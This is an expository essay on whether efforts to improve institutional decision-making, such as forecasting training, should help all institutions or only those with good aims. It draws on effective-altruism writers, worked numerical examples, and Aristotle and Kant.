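# Value-neutral and value-aligned improvement of institutional decision-making

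## What it means to improve an institution's decisions

Improving institutional decision-making means helping governments, companies, foundations and other organizations reason and choose better. People who work on it train forecasters, redesign committees and voting rules, build tools for pooling expert opinion, and advise officials on how to weigh evidence. Much of the recent argument over whether this work does good comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the most useful ways to spend money and working time. They disagree about how much the answer depends on the institution's goals.

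A short training course illustrates the disagreement. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course that took less than an hour, during a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course improved people's accuracy by 6 to 11% over a control group, as measured by the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Such a course could help epidemiologists in a health ministry predict where an outbreak will spread, or help secret police officers predict which dissidents will try to leave the country. Nobody seems to have compared the two uses, but the course teaches people to put probabilities on events, and there is no obvious reason why it would help the police less. The disagreement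 is about whether to offer the course to both groups.

### Aims, decision quality and value alignment

The Effective Institutions Project, a group with roots in effective altruism that studies how powerful organizations make decisions, published a framework in August 2021 with working definitions of the main terms. It defines an institution as a formally organized group of people, usually a legal entity such as a ministry, company or foundation. "The media" and "the public" are too diffuse to count. Decision-making covers everything leading up to an institution's actions that the institution controls, from choosing its fundamental purpose to settling the daily details of a program. The breadth of this definition causes some of the later confusion. Because choosing a purpose counts as a decision, "better decisions" can mean either better ways of reaching a purpose or a better purpose.

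An institution's aims are the goals it actually pursues, which may differ from its stated mission. Its staff have their own priorities and incentives, which can conflict with the official goal (economists call this the principal-agent problem). The Project gives the example of an agency that cares more about keeping its access to power than about results for the people it serves. Where such cynicism is deeply embedded in the culture, the Project suggests treating the revealed preference as the real goal.

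Decision quality is how well an institution's way of deciding serves its own aims, whatever they are. Researchers have no standard measure of it. Some have asked decision-makers to rate their own choices afterwards, and others have looked at outcomes such as company earnings. But outcomes depend partly on luck: a ministry that stockpiles vaccine against an epidemic that never comes may still have decided well. The Project therefore looks at process. It adapted a scheme that a consulting firm, Strategic Decisions Group, developed in the 1980s with Ronald Howard, a pioneer of decision analysis, and arrived at four elements:

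- The institution's stated goals match the goals that its conduct reveals.
- Important decisions get attention and resources roughly in proportion to their consequences. This includes noticing that there is a decision to make at all.
- Decision-makers consider a wide range of promising options. Professional teams tend to look at too few when the stakes are high, and public consultation, brainstorming or a deliberate search for vulnerabilities can widen the list.
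- Judgments and predictions are accurate, both about the present state of the world and about what would follow from each option. The forecasting course belongs here.

A secret police force could do well on most of these criteria. Its chiefs could concentrate on their largest operations, consider many ways of carrying them out, and predict the results accurately. The match between stated and actual goals is less simple. Suppose the goal in the force's charter is public safety, but its officers actually protect a ruler. The officers could close the gap by starting to protect the public, or the ruler could close it by rewriting the charter. Either step would raise decision quality as the Project defines it, but rewriting the charter would not help the dissidents.

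An institution's value alignment is how far its aims agree with the wellbeing of everyone its decisions affect. The Project considers an institution more altruistic when it takes into account more of the people it affects, beyond its most direct, powerful or visible stakeholders. Judging this requires a standard of what is good, and the Project designed its framework so that users could choose their own. It worked through two standards. One counts wellbeing-adjusted life years, which extend a unit that health economists use to combine length and quality of life. The other counts reductions in existential risk, the risk of events that would permanently and drastically reduce the value the future could hold. An institution can be judged differently depending on the standard. For example, a government that ran excellent public services but also funded reckless experiments on dangerous viruses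 might look well aligned on ten years of wellbeing and badly aligned on existential risk.

### Ways of improving decisions

Value-neutral improvement raises decision quality without changing an institution's aims or choosing which institutions to help based on their aims. A public prediction market is an example. Traders bet on whether an event will happen, the price gives a running estimate of its probability, and any ministry, company or militia can read it. The label applies to a whole program of work, since the same technique can be neutral in one program and not in another. A forecasting course open to everyone is value-neutral, but the same course is not if the trainers accept the health ministry and turn away the secret police.

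Value-aligned improvement is any approach that takes aims into account. One version, targeted improvement, raises decision quality only where aims are already good. For example, *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a profile by the nonprofit career adviser 80,000 Hours, recommends bringing the best-proven techniques to organizations that direct large sums toward important world problems, such as the Gates Foundation. In practice, choosing institutions by their aims becomes mixed with choosing them by their power. The profile's list of promising workplaces also includes the American and British defense ministries. The Effective Institutions Project's *A landscape analysis of institutional improvement* (2022) profiled 41 institutions and estimated how much good a large, well-designed philanthropic investment in each might do. Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, the US National Security Council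 and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party all ranked in the top ten, both for wellbeing over ten years and for existential risk over a hundred. An institution evidently didn't need good intentions to be included, even though the Project by then described technical help as help for "a well-intentioned institution."

The other version of value-aligned improvement changes an institution's aims. 80,000 Hours groups Wales's Future Generations Commissioner with other attempts to make governments systematically consider people who will live later and have no votes or purchasing power now. Such an office could fully succeed in changing whose interests count even if the government's forecasts stayed as poor as before and officials became no better at serving those interests.

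Some reforms are hard to classify as value-neutral or not, because the answer can depend on a prior judgment about what the institution was pursuing. The Effective Institutions Project divides methods, "broadly if imperfectly," into technical ones such as training and prediction markets, which build skill, and socio-political ones such as anti-corruption measures and advocacy campaigns, which shift incentives and power. If a ministry of public works aims to build roads and a few officials steal from it, an anti-corruption drive raises the quality of its decisions. But if theft is so widespread that enriching officials has become the ministry's real aim, the same drive changes that aim.

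### Where the distinction came from

In September 2017, 80,000 Hours published a profile by Jess Whittlestone that put institutional decision-making among the most pressing problems to work on. The announcement, *New problem profile* (2017), opened with the American invasion of Iraq. Intelligence analysts had called it "highly probable" that Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this to mean near-certainty, though it could as easily have meant 70 or 80%. The announcement also gave a less innocent account, in which the government had already decided to invade and that decision shaped how intelligence was collected. Training in probability might have helped officials who misread a phrase, but it would have done much less for officials who had made up their minds. 80,000 Hours treated both failures as cases of poor decision-making, and offered better decisions as a way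 for humanity to tackle many problems at once, including ones nobody has noticed yet.

A volunteer working group took up the subject in December 2020. In its founding post, Moss, Clayton and Green wrote that the field should make the biggest decisions of the world's key institutions better in two ways, in their "technical quality" and in their "EA alignment", where "EA" stands for effective altruism. The definition combined the two aims, although an institution can make progress on one without the other. Their list of seven possible improvements also mixed them, including bringing an institution's goals closer to effective altruist values alongside widening its options and designing new institutions well.

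The group then asked people in and around the movement what they thought the field should include. It received 74 responses and published the results in June 2021, by which time it had become the Effective Institutions Project. Every respondent put the governance, leadership and culture of whole institutions at least somewhat in scope. Only 62% said the same of "Determining goals and developing strategies to achieve them", the lowest share for any of the nine fields. This field also divided people most, with 27% calling it mostly out of scope and 23% fully in scope. They disagreed more about goals than strategies. Among those who rated the topics within that field, 96% put strategic planning at least somewhat in scope, against 54% for ethics. Most of those who commented on the definition disliked its wording about alignment with effective altruism. The sample was small, and the organizers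 recruited it largely from people who were already interested. Still, the survey is fair evidence that people who used the same name for their work disagreed about whether that work should address an institution's aims.

Lizka Vaintrob's *Disentangling "Improving Institutional Decision-Making"* (2021) distinguishes value-neutral work from work that Vaintrob calls "value-oriented" (value-aligned, in the terms above), and divides the latter into choosing institutions and changing their aims. Vaintrob was then an intern at Rethink Priorities, a research organization, and was finishing a project on prediction markets. Trying to write a framework for judging whether support for such markets does good had left Vaintrob confused about what the wider field was for. Vaintrob favored taking aims into account because better decisions can make a harmful institution more harmful. The current 80,000 Hours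 profile recommends the post.

The question has come up again with artificial intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2025) encourages a few hundred people to work on AI tools for tasks such as forecasting, fact-checking and negotiation, and concedes that these tools will sometimes help people achieve harmful goals. A forecasting system raises the same issue as an hour-long course, but on a larger scale because thousands of agencies can run it at once.

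Philosophers distinguished skill from purpose in a similar way long before the distinction was applied to institutions. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal a person has set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. A clever bad man may calculate correctly and get what he wanted, which will be a great evil. Aristotle therefore separates deliberating well without qualification from deliberating well toward a particular end, which is what decision quality, as defined above, means. Practical wisdom requires goodness as well as cleverness, because wickedness deceives people about the ends from which their reasoning starts. Kant is harsher in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He argues that intelligence, judgment and other talents of the mind can become extremely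 bad without a good will to direct them. He says the same of self-control and calm deliberation, which are close to what a modern course in decision-making tries to teach. For Kant, "the coolness of a villain" makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. Both philosophers were writing about persons, and the comparison with institutions is limited. A legislature can change a ministry's purpose with one vote, but a person's character can't be changed that way, and a ministry full of decent people can efficiently carry out a cruel law.

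People who favor improving decisions at all institutions reply that malicious actors are uncommon and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or failed cooperation, so better tools will prevent more harm than they enable. Advocates of targeted improvement would improve decisions only at institutions whose aims are already good, and so would not help the secret police. Others would try to improve the aims themselves, or would build asymmetric tools, which help good or true causes more than bad or false ones no matter who uses them.

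## The case for improving decision-making everywhere

Someone can support offering the forecasting course to everyone, without sympathizing with the secret police, because they believe that tools open to all institutions do more good than harm overall, even counting what the police do with them. Few writers defend this whole claim. The best arguments for it are scattered among writers who were often discussing something else or who accepted only part of it.

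### Rare malice and common error

Zershaaneh Qureshi, who wrote the 2025 article on AI tools for 80,000 Hours, responds to the worry about harmful users by guessing that genuinely malicious actors are "just not that common" and that most harmful decisions happen because people misunderstand a situation, do not foresee the consequences of their actions, or miss a settlement that would have been better for everyone. Fact-checking systems could help with misunderstanding, forecasting systems with unforeseen consequences, and negotiation systems with missed settlements. If the guess is right, giving such tools to everyone should prevent more bad outcomes than it enables.

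Qureshi's case of missed settlements is the most developed, because it draws on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each state can then expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would prefer any division of the territory that leaves each with more than 30. If they fight anyway, Fearon's explanation is that they had trouble sharing information or making reliable commitments. One state may be stronger than it looks but unable to prove it without revealing its plans. Or it may expect to grow stronger and have no reliable way to promise that it won't demand more later. A trusted method of checking such claims could make a peaceful division possible without either government becoming kinder.

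Qureshi's other main example is companies that pollute rivers, where the cause is less certain. A company may not know what its waste does, in which case better monitoring would help. Or it may know and carry on because the harm falls on people downstream. Negotiation would then help only if those people had something to bargain with, such as a legal right to clean water. Such indifference is neither malice nor error, and it could account for a great deal of harm. Industrial farming, one of Vaintrob's examples of a very harmful activity, doesn't depend on anyone hating animals, and better forecasts of feed prices would help farmers raise more of them.

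Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, used the frequency of unintended harm to argue the other way. Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, was interviewing Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had become a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Wiblin preferred work on specific problems, partly because tools that raise general productivity also help people who are doing harm, intentionally or not. He thought unintentionally harmful activity might even be most of what people do, in which case speeding everything up is a poor idea.

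Wiblin and Qureshi agree that much harm is unintended, but they reach different conclusions largely because they have different tools in mind. A machine that makes a factory run faster increases any harm its owners haven't noticed, while a forecast that shows them the harm gives them a chance to stop. Later in the same conversation, Wiblin viewed forecasting more favorably because he thought most countries would be happy for other countries to foresee the effects of their own actions. The argument that malice is rare is therefore a stronger case for tools that reveal consequences than for tools that help an organization carry out its existing decisions more efficiently. Even for forecasting, the argument rests on a guess, because Qureshi does not count past cases. Historical evidence on error and intent could strengthen or overturn that guess.

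### The average institution

Institutions exist to benefit someone, and few make harming anyone a priority. Many also add to economic growth while pursuing private aims. Vaintrob, who set out this argument before rejecting it as insufficient, thought it plausible that most institutions lean somewhat toward the public good. If so, making all of them better at what they already do should help on average.

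Vaintrob's reply starts from a rough formula:

Benefit = value alignment × decision quality × other factors

Value alignment can be negative, in which case better decisions produce more harm. The formula's other factors include the institution's power. The formula implies that the effect of a neutral tool depends on how much good and harm institutions do in total, and the number of good institutions is a poor guide to that. Suppose 90 out of 100 institutions each do one unit of good a year, and the other ten each do ten units of harm. Although the typical institution is benign, a tool that makes all 100 of them 10% more effective adds 9 units of good and 10 units of harm a year.

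Vaintrob suspected that the real world might look like this. The examples included industrial farming and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Vaintrob had seen no analysis showing that a few overwhelmingly harmful institutions are unlikely enough to ignore, but offered none showing that they outweigh the rest. Nobody on either side seems to have estimated the total effect.

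Democratic governments complicate the argument further. A voting reform may help a government carry out its citizens' wishes more faithfully, but citizens may care too little about foreigners, animals or people not yet born. Vaintrob argued that the benefit of such a reform depends on what voters want, which its supporters seldom discuss.

Ian David Moss, a co-author of the working group's founding post, replied to Vaintrob that the formula gave decision quality too much prominence, because in the short term an institution's resources matter far more. The government of Denmark may make better decisions on average than the government of the United States, but American decisions have larger effects. This correction probably helps Vaintrob's case, because it means a few powerful institutions dominate the total, and we can infer little about them from a reassuring fact about the average institution.

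A better objection from supporters of neutral improvement is that the formula leaves little room for harm done by mistake. It treats a well-meaning institution as useless at worst, as long as its decision quality stays above zero. Vaintrob allowed for negative decision quality, as in an animal welfare group so clumsy that it turns the public against its own cause, but guessed that such institutions are rare, unimportant or short-lived. Qureshi thinks that mistakes lie behind most harmful decisions. Both could be right, since Vaintrob was counting institutions and Qureshi was counting decisions. A government may do good in most years and then blunder into a needless war. Its average performance would look respectable, but the main benefit of better judgment would be avoiding the war.

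### Problems nobody has foreseen

A skill that works on many problems will also work on some that nobody has noticed yet. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, used this idea to compare broad and targeted efforts to help future generations. Targeted efforts aim at a specific effect, such as preventing an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad efforts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on indirect benefits that nobody can predict in detail. The framers of the US Constitution could have known that their choices would matter for a long time, but they would have found it hard to say beforehand which measures to take. Beckstead therefore thought that promising ways to make lasting improvements might be quite indirect, and he included better science, better political systems and greater collective wisdom among them. He did not conclude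 that broad efforts were superior, because he thought nobody knew how broad or narrow the best opportunities were.

In the 2017 interview with Wiblin, Beckstead said that improving the judgment of people and institutions was perhaps the best example of a broad effort. He imagined a world in which governments and pundits made precise forecasts and were held accountable for them. Such a world would be better prepared for many outcomes, including ones no one had thought of.

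The historical argument for broad efforts uses thought experiments about people in the past. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Broad vs. narrow interventions* quotes one from Beckstead, in which a man in 1500 reads a novel that describes a telephone and wants future people to make the best possible use of rapid long-distance communication. Drafting telephone designs would waste his time, and he would do better to become a teacher or defend science against political and religious threats. Gwern Branwen, also quoted there, describes an Englishman of 1500 who wants to prevent the destruction of humanity and so spends his life researching the Devil. Brian Tomasik's altruist of 1800 would almost certainly have misjudged which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and mutually beneficial social institutions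 would be important.

These examples support broad work more clearly than neutral work. Peace is an aim, and Tomasik already approved of the aims of institutions that benefit everyone. An altruist in 1800 who helped every army in Europe plan better would also have raised general competence, but it is much less clear that later generations would have benefited.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a more general case for giving people greater means to pursue whatever they want. In *Flow-through effects* (2013), he judged that economic development and "general human empowerment" were likely to be substantially good on balance. He extended the argument to disasters in Open Philanthropy's *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*. He believed that much of the danger of global catastrophe comes from risks "that remain unarticulated and unimagined," and that a richer and more capable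 world would have more resources to anticipate and adapt to them. Faster development might bring an engineered pandemic closer, but it would also bring the technology to manage one closer, and so might shorten the dangerous period in between. He also expected faster development to improve decision-making.

Karnofsky (2014) argued in *The Moral Value of the Far Future* that people who took clear opportunities to do good have done more for the distant future than people who acted on speculative theories about it. He gave the steam engine as one example. This was his reading of history rather than a systematic comparison of the two groups, and successful inventions are easier to remember than harmful ones.

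Karnofsky conceded that empowering people who are especially likely to add to a risk can increase the total danger. A program that doesn't consider participants' aims cannot guard against this, since it would train the staff of a reckless virus laboratory along with everyone else. He also conceded that slower development could be safer if someone has identified a risk before the technology exists and has a promising plan to avert it, though he knew of no compelling example.

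The philosopher Toby Ord objects to the comparison with earlier centuries. According to the same wiki entry, *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, he argues that most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the mid-twentieth century. People can now prepare for nuclear war, which Tomasik's altruist could not have done. Ord adds that broad efforts already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, so even someone who thinks broad work is somewhat more useful in principle should put additional money into targeted work.

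Beckstead moved in the same direction. By 2017 he thought people could anticipate some dangers well enough to prepare for them, especially those from AI. He told Wiblin that he had once waited for better-informed people to give a "secret argument" that AI mattered less than it seemed, but had largely not heard one. He still thought broad work made more sense for anyone who expected only unknown unknowns beyond the next five or ten years.

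In the same interview Beckstead explained how faster progress could be safer or more dangerous. Some risks build up every year, such as the risk of war once countries have large nuclear arsenals. Others come all at once, when people first acquire a technology. If the yearly risk is *r*, the dangerous period lasts *T* years and the one-time risk is *s*, the total risk is roughly *rT* + *s*, as long as the risks are small. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, shortening the period from 100 years to 50 lowers the total by about five percentage points. But people would have less time to prepare for the new technology, and if that raised *s* by more than five points, the total risk would rise.

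Better judgment has an advantage over faster growth here because it could lower both risks without shortening the time for preparation. Beckstead and Wiblin agreed that spreading good moral values was almost certain to be either harmless or helpful. Beckstead suggested that the same might be true of greater wisdom, better predictions and "more functional bureaucracies." This is hardest to accept for bureaucracies, because a well-run bureaucracy, including a secret police force, serves whoever directs it.

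Vaintrob shared the intuition that more clarity and competence would be good, but thought the route from them to any particular benefit was too vague to justify a whole field of work. For example, a company might publish reviews of its failed decisions, other companies might copy it, and public debate might eventually become more honest. Vaintrob compared general decision-making tools to basic research, which people in effective altruism tend to support when someone can point to a clear use. Supporters can fairly answer that nobody can say in advance how a skill will help with problems that are still unknown, but the harm it might do is just as uncertain.

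### Who adopts the tools and who accepts the help

The calculation so far is based on good and harmful institutions adopting a new tool at the same rate. The result can change if well-meaning institutions adopt it more often. If 60% of the benign institutions in the 100-institution example adopt the tool and only 30% of the harmful ones do, it adds 5.4 units of good and 3 units of harm, even though the harmful institutions still do more harm in total than the benign ones do good.

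Vaintrob found this possibility implausible. Some extremely harmful institutions are efficient and quick to adopt technology, while many benign ones are slow to change. Vaintrob thought it safest to assume that, without a deliberate effort to steer tools toward good institutions, adoption is unrelated to an institution's aims.

Moss thought this dismissed the argument too quickly. Professional networks are small and have little contact with each other, and people in effective altruism had only recently begun to work on institutional decisions. A tool that anyone could use might therefore reach mostly people its builders knew, and those people would tend to be well-intentioned. Moss believed something like this was happening with Metaculus, a public website that combines many people's forecasts. Vaintrob called this a really good point, though neither of them had figures on who used the site.

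The network effect is plausible for a new and obscure method, but it probably weakens as the method succeeds. Once a tool is well known and marketed, anyone with a budget can find it. Qureshi, writing four years later about AI, expects the most powerful actors to have better technology than everyone else by default. Powerful institutions aren't necessarily bad, but their early access would have little to do with friendships among altruists. Moss, too, preferred value-aligned work overall, and warned that institutions with bad aims may gain power more easily because they rule out fewer options on ethical grounds.

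The last argument is practical. Institutions resist changes that take effort now and promise only abstract benefits later, and 80,000 Hours, in its general profile, considers this perhaps the main concern about the field. It suggests that reformers may overcome this resistance by showing decision-makers that a technique serves objectives they already have. For example, a ministry may welcome a course that makes its budget forecasts more accurate but refuse one that begins by questioning the ministry's purpose. Similarly, respondents to the Effective Institutions Project's survey who disliked the phrase about alignment with effective altruism most often feared that it would put outsiders off, and several wanted projects to explicitly follow institutions' own preferences.

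Vaintrob did not answer this argument directly, but accepted that changing an institution's aims may be very difficult and thought it would be unreasonable for the field to work only on aims. The argument is much weaker against choosing which institutions to help. Trainers can turn down the secret police and still help the health ministry without raising ethics or mentioning the refusal. An institution's willingness to accept help is also poor evidence that the help will do good, since the secret police would be just as willing to accept help with their own objectives.

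### Misuse and wide access

The general profile by 80,000 Hours lists four main arguments against prioritizing better decision-making: the best methods are unclear and some already get plenty of attention, working directly on a pressing problem may be more useful, institutions are hard to change, and there may be better ways to help people solve the world's problems. It does not list the danger of strengthening a harmful institution. Perhaps 80,000 Hours thought that its emphasis on institutions working on important problems addressed this danger, but important problems attract institutions with many different aims, including defense ministries.

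Qureshi's article on AI tools treats misuse as one of three main objections. Groups with better forecasting or negotiation systems could gain illegitimate advantages over groups without them and, in an extreme case, seize power. Qureshi's safeguard is wide access, because no single group should be able to get dangerously far ahead if many people have the tools and key institutions know how to use them. Qureshi doubts this will happen by itself and asks people who enter the field to work for it.

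80,000 Hours also cites a warning from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, that a step toward more coordination may not be an improvement, even though everyone coordinating with everyone is much better than everyone acting alone. Three companies that learn to negotiate better with each other may use the skill to fix prices, leaving their customers worse off until the customers can organize too. Qureshi therefore advises developers to consider how each tool could be misused and to prefer tools that are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones. This advice departs from strict neutrality and comes close to recommending asymmetric tools.

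Wide access to decision-making tools works best when the people at risk can use the same tools to protect themselves. A small country with good forecasts is harder for a large one to surprise. Dissidents would gain less than the secret police from the same forecasting system, because the police also have informers, files and prisons, which give them more ways to act on a prediction. Farm animals and people not yet born cannot use the tools at all.

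## The case for choosing institutions whose aims are already good

Targeted improvement means helping only institutions whose aims are already good, as when trainers accept the health ministry and turn away the secret police. The simplest argument for it comes from Vaintrob's rough formula, which multiplies an institution's value alignment by its decision quality and by other factors, such as its power. Adding a few numbers to the formula indicates when helping every institution does more harm than good and how much effort is worth spending on choosing among them.

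### One improvement, opposite effects

Vaintrob draws each institution as a point on a graph, with decision quality on the horizontal axis and value alignment on the vertical. The institution's benefit is the area of the rectangle between that point and the origin, counted as negative if the point lies below the horizontal axis. Better decisions make the rectangle wider. A well-meaning charity with chaotic management has a tall, narrow rectangle, so a little extra width adds a lot of good. For a company whose only aim is to open giant factory farms, the same extra width adds harm. An institution with nearly neutral aims has a nearly flat rectangle, so better decisions there make little difference to the rest of the world.

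An institution can be highly value-aligned without being altruistic. Vaintrob would count a finance company that cares only about profit as value-aligned if pursuing it happens to bring a lot of value to the world.

An example with invented numbers shows how the sign can change. Suppose alignment ranges from −1 to +1. Nine institutions each have an alignment of +0.5 and a power of 1, and a tenth has an alignment of −0.8 and a power of 10. A training program raises decision quality by 0.1 wherever it runs.

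| | Training everyone | Training only the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Nine benign institutions | 9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = +0.45 | +0.45 |
| One harmful institution | −0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.80 | 0 |
| Total change in benefit | −0.35 | +0.45 |

The average alignment of the ten institutions is +0.37, which fits Vaintrob's best guess that institutions are at least slightly benign on average. Training all ten still does harm, because the effect depends on the sum of each institution's alignment times its power, which is −3.5.

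Assuming that one institution in ten is harmful is not especially pessimistic. Vaintrob's sketch put the share at roughly 30%, a commenter suggested 10%, and Vaintrob replied that the commenter was probably right. The result depends more on how much power the harmful institution is assumed to have. If its power were about 5.6, training everyone would break even, and if it were lower, the training would do some good.

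Choosing also takes time that could be spent on training. Suppose the harmful institution's power is only 2, so that training everyone brings +0.29. If vetting applicants leaves time to train only five of the nine benign institutions, the selective program brings +0.25, and training everyone is better. With a power of 10, the selective program is much better even if it reaches only those five. The case for choosing is therefore strongest where a few institutions could do enormous damage, and weak for something like a course for small businesses.

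The formula implies that if better decisions at harmful institutions do harm, worse decisions there do good, so reformers could help the world by burdening such institutions with pointless procedures. Vaintrob mentions this kind of sabotage for completeness but rejects it, because it can easily go wrong and would probably be bad for the world. That is surely right, but the formula doesn't explain why. Part of the explanation may be that a badly aligned institution can also do harm by accident, as might happen if a hostile government with nuclear weapons had officers who misread their radar.

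### Benevolence, intelligence and power

A year before Vaintrob's post, Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain reached a similar conclusion in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (2020). Their framework rates any actor, from one person to a government or humanity as a whole, on those three qualities.

Benevolence is how well an actor's moral beliefs or values fit the goal of improving the long-term future. Aird and Shovelain's rough scale runs from a person moved only by impartial altruism, through a typical person who mixes self-interest with common-sense morality, down to terrorists, dictators and sadists. Factual mistakes do not lower an actor's benevolence. Two people may care equally about future generations even if one works to reduce existential risk and the other campaigns against nuclear power, Aird and Shovelain's example of a misguided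 plan.

Intelligence covers the intellectual abilities and factual beliefs that help an actor make and carry out plans that suit its values. It includes forecasting and coordinating with others, so it is close to decision quality. Power covers everything else that helps an actor carry out its plans, such as money, political office, persuasiveness and physical force.

Aird and Shovelain illustrate the differences between benevolence, intelligence and power with a group of people on an island that has a lush forest and a pit of lava. A benevolent leader wants to get the group to the forest. An intelligent one knows where the forest is, and a powerful one has the charisma and food supplies to get everyone there. If a benevolent leader has confused the forest with the lava, more food and charisma will only bring the group to the lava sooner, but better information may turn the group around. They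 therefore consider it safer to increase an actor's intelligence than its power, because intelligence can change which plan the actor chooses, while power mostly affects how far the actor gets with it. Power can sometimes change the plan too, since a rich foundation can hire analysts and learn from them that its plan was wrong.

More benevolence is almost never harmful in this framework. More intelligence is harmful if the actor's benevolence is below some threshold, because its plans then become "well-guided towards bad goals." More power is harmful if the actor's combined benevolence and intelligence are below a threshold. For example, a politician might want to benefit all countries and generations but believe that this requires developing every technology as fast as possible. By Aird and Shovelain's reasoning, helping this politician win office may be bad, but explaining the risks of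 new technologies to them may be good.

An actor can fall below the threshold without being malicious. Aird and Shovelain suggest that it may be harmful to inform even "somewhat nationalistic or short-sighted" policymakers about emerging technologies. If so, the guess at 80,000 Hours that malicious actors are uncommon is less reassuring than it seems, because nationalism and short-sightedness are very common in governments.

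Aird and Shovelain do not give an exact threshold, and they think it depends on what the actor would learn. A military government that is selfish but not sadistic could safely learn about global priorities research, the study of which world problems matter most, but not more about biotechnology. Global priorities research is much more useful to someone who wants to benefit the world than to someone who wants to get rich or hurt people, while knowledge of biotechnology could help a government with bad aims build weapons. (The researcher Carl Shulman replied that many resources, including science and democracy, are also more useful for some goals than others.) A general forecasting course is harder to judge, because the skill that helps secret police predict where dissidents will go might also help them foresee that a crackdown will cause a revolt.

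The three qualities multiply each other's effects, as the terms in Vaintrob's formula do. Aird and Shovelain therefore advise extra care before giving scholarships or training to wealthy or well-connected people who seem to have harmful goals. By the same reasoning, facts and training do the most good when given to benevolent people who already have influence.

Targeting works only if the help stays with the people who receive it. A commenter on Aird and Shovelain's post asked how easily an idea would spread from a benevolent actor to a malevolent one, and Aird agreed that ideas that spread easily are harder to target. In the example of ten institutions above, if the harmful institution picks up a fraction *f* of the improvement, the total is 0.45 − 0.80*f*, which stays positive as long as *f* is below about 56%. Advice on reorganizing a particular ministry probably spreads very little. A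 published forecasting manual is available to everyone, so paying for one is closer to value-neutral work, even if its writers had only good institutions in mind.

The framework fits individuals better than institutions. Aird and Shovelain note that a company's main goals may not be the main goals of any director or employee, so a group's benevolence is not simply the sum or average of its members' benevolence. Another commenter pointed out that outside incentives may matter more than morality, especially in large organizations. Aird thought incentives belonged under benevolence but admitted that they were not "a super clean fit." Trainers who meet ten decent officials from a ministry therefore learn fairly little about how the ministry will use its new skills.

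### Estimating the risk at a particular institution

In its 2021 framework, the Effective Institutions Project turned this worry into a question that a funder can try to answer with a number. One of the framework's two models is for people who have a specific reform in mind at a specific institution, and they use it to estimate the benefits, risks and cost. Most of the risk questions concern clumsy involvement by outsiders, who might spoil a reform already under way, crowd out a better attempt in the next five years, or make it harder to change other institutions later.

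The remaining question is how likely an institution is, after a successful reform, to use its improved skills to benefit its direct constituents "at the expense of everyone else," and how much harm would result. An institution can do this without bad intentions. The Effective Institutions Project considers it unreasonable to expect that a country's military will ever care as much about foreigners as about its own citizens. A defense ministry that plans better may protect its citizens more effectively and also frighten its neighbors more.

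The risk and the benefit can be compared directly if they are measured in the same units. Suppose a reform would bring an institution's constituents 1,000 wellbeing-adjusted life years but has a one-in-five chance of depriving outsiders of 5,000. The expected loss is also 1,000, which cancels out the benefit. The estimate of harm to outsiders is likely to be much less reliable than the estimate of the benefit to constituents. As a commenter on the Effective Institutions Project's framework observed, people inside an organization learn quickly whether a decision was good for the organization, but slowly, if at all, whether it was good for the world.

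The Effective Institutions Project applied the question to a ballot initiative about foreign aid in Zürich and found no significant concern. That was an easy case because the initiative was meant to help foreigners. The framework includes no worked example of a powerful institution with narrow loyalties, where the answer could have changed the recommendation.

The other model, meant for comparing many institutions quickly, leaves out accidental harm. The Effective Institutions Project explains that such harm depends too much on a reform's details and who leads it, so the model gives only an upper bound on the good that reformers might do. Its example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. The Project estimated that the agency's decisions might account for at most 0.171 percentage points of existential risk over the next century, mostly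 through pandemics. It guessed that deliberate reform could remove 60% of this and that other reformers would achieve half of the improvement anyway. New reformers could therefore reduce the risk by at most 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points.

Every factor in that calculation is positive, so the score can't be negative. This is tolerable for a drug regulator, whose mission is close to the public interest. A secret police force would also score highly, because the gap between the worst and the best it could do is huge. But most of that score would come from the possibility that the force stops persecuting people, which a forecasting course does little to bring about. The Effective Institutions Project planned to use this model to rank the world's most important institutions, and suggested then using the more specific model to find good opportunities.

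### How far the multiplication holds

Moss's main criticism of the formula was that an institution's resources matter more than its decision quality in the short term. Moss therefore proposed replacing decision quality with overall capability and treating better decisions as one way to increase it. Vaintrob preferred to add power as a third axis, so that an institution's impact would be the volume of a box rather than the area of a rectangle.

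Both suspected that power and decision quality are related. Moss thought the relationship was stronger over long periods, and stronger for companies and media organizations than for foundations and local governments. If good decisions gradually bring more power, the simple calculation understates the effect of improving them. Suppose training raises the harmful institution's decision quality from 0.5 to 0.6, and better decisions later raise its power from 10 to 12. Its yearly harm grows from 4 to 5.76, an increase of 1.76 rather than the 0.80 shown in the table. Benign institutions can grow in the same way, but good decisions do not usually let a local government expand into neighboring towns.

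The formula also assumes that alignment and decision quality can vary independently. Linch Zhang, a colleague of Vaintrob's at Rethink Priorities, thought this was not literally true but a good start. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argued that bad values lead to bad decisions, so the two can't be separate axes. Another commenter replied that a terrorist organization could be "outstandingly good at producing outstandingly bad outcomes." Skill and bad aims can therefore occur together, though this example doesn't establish how often they do.

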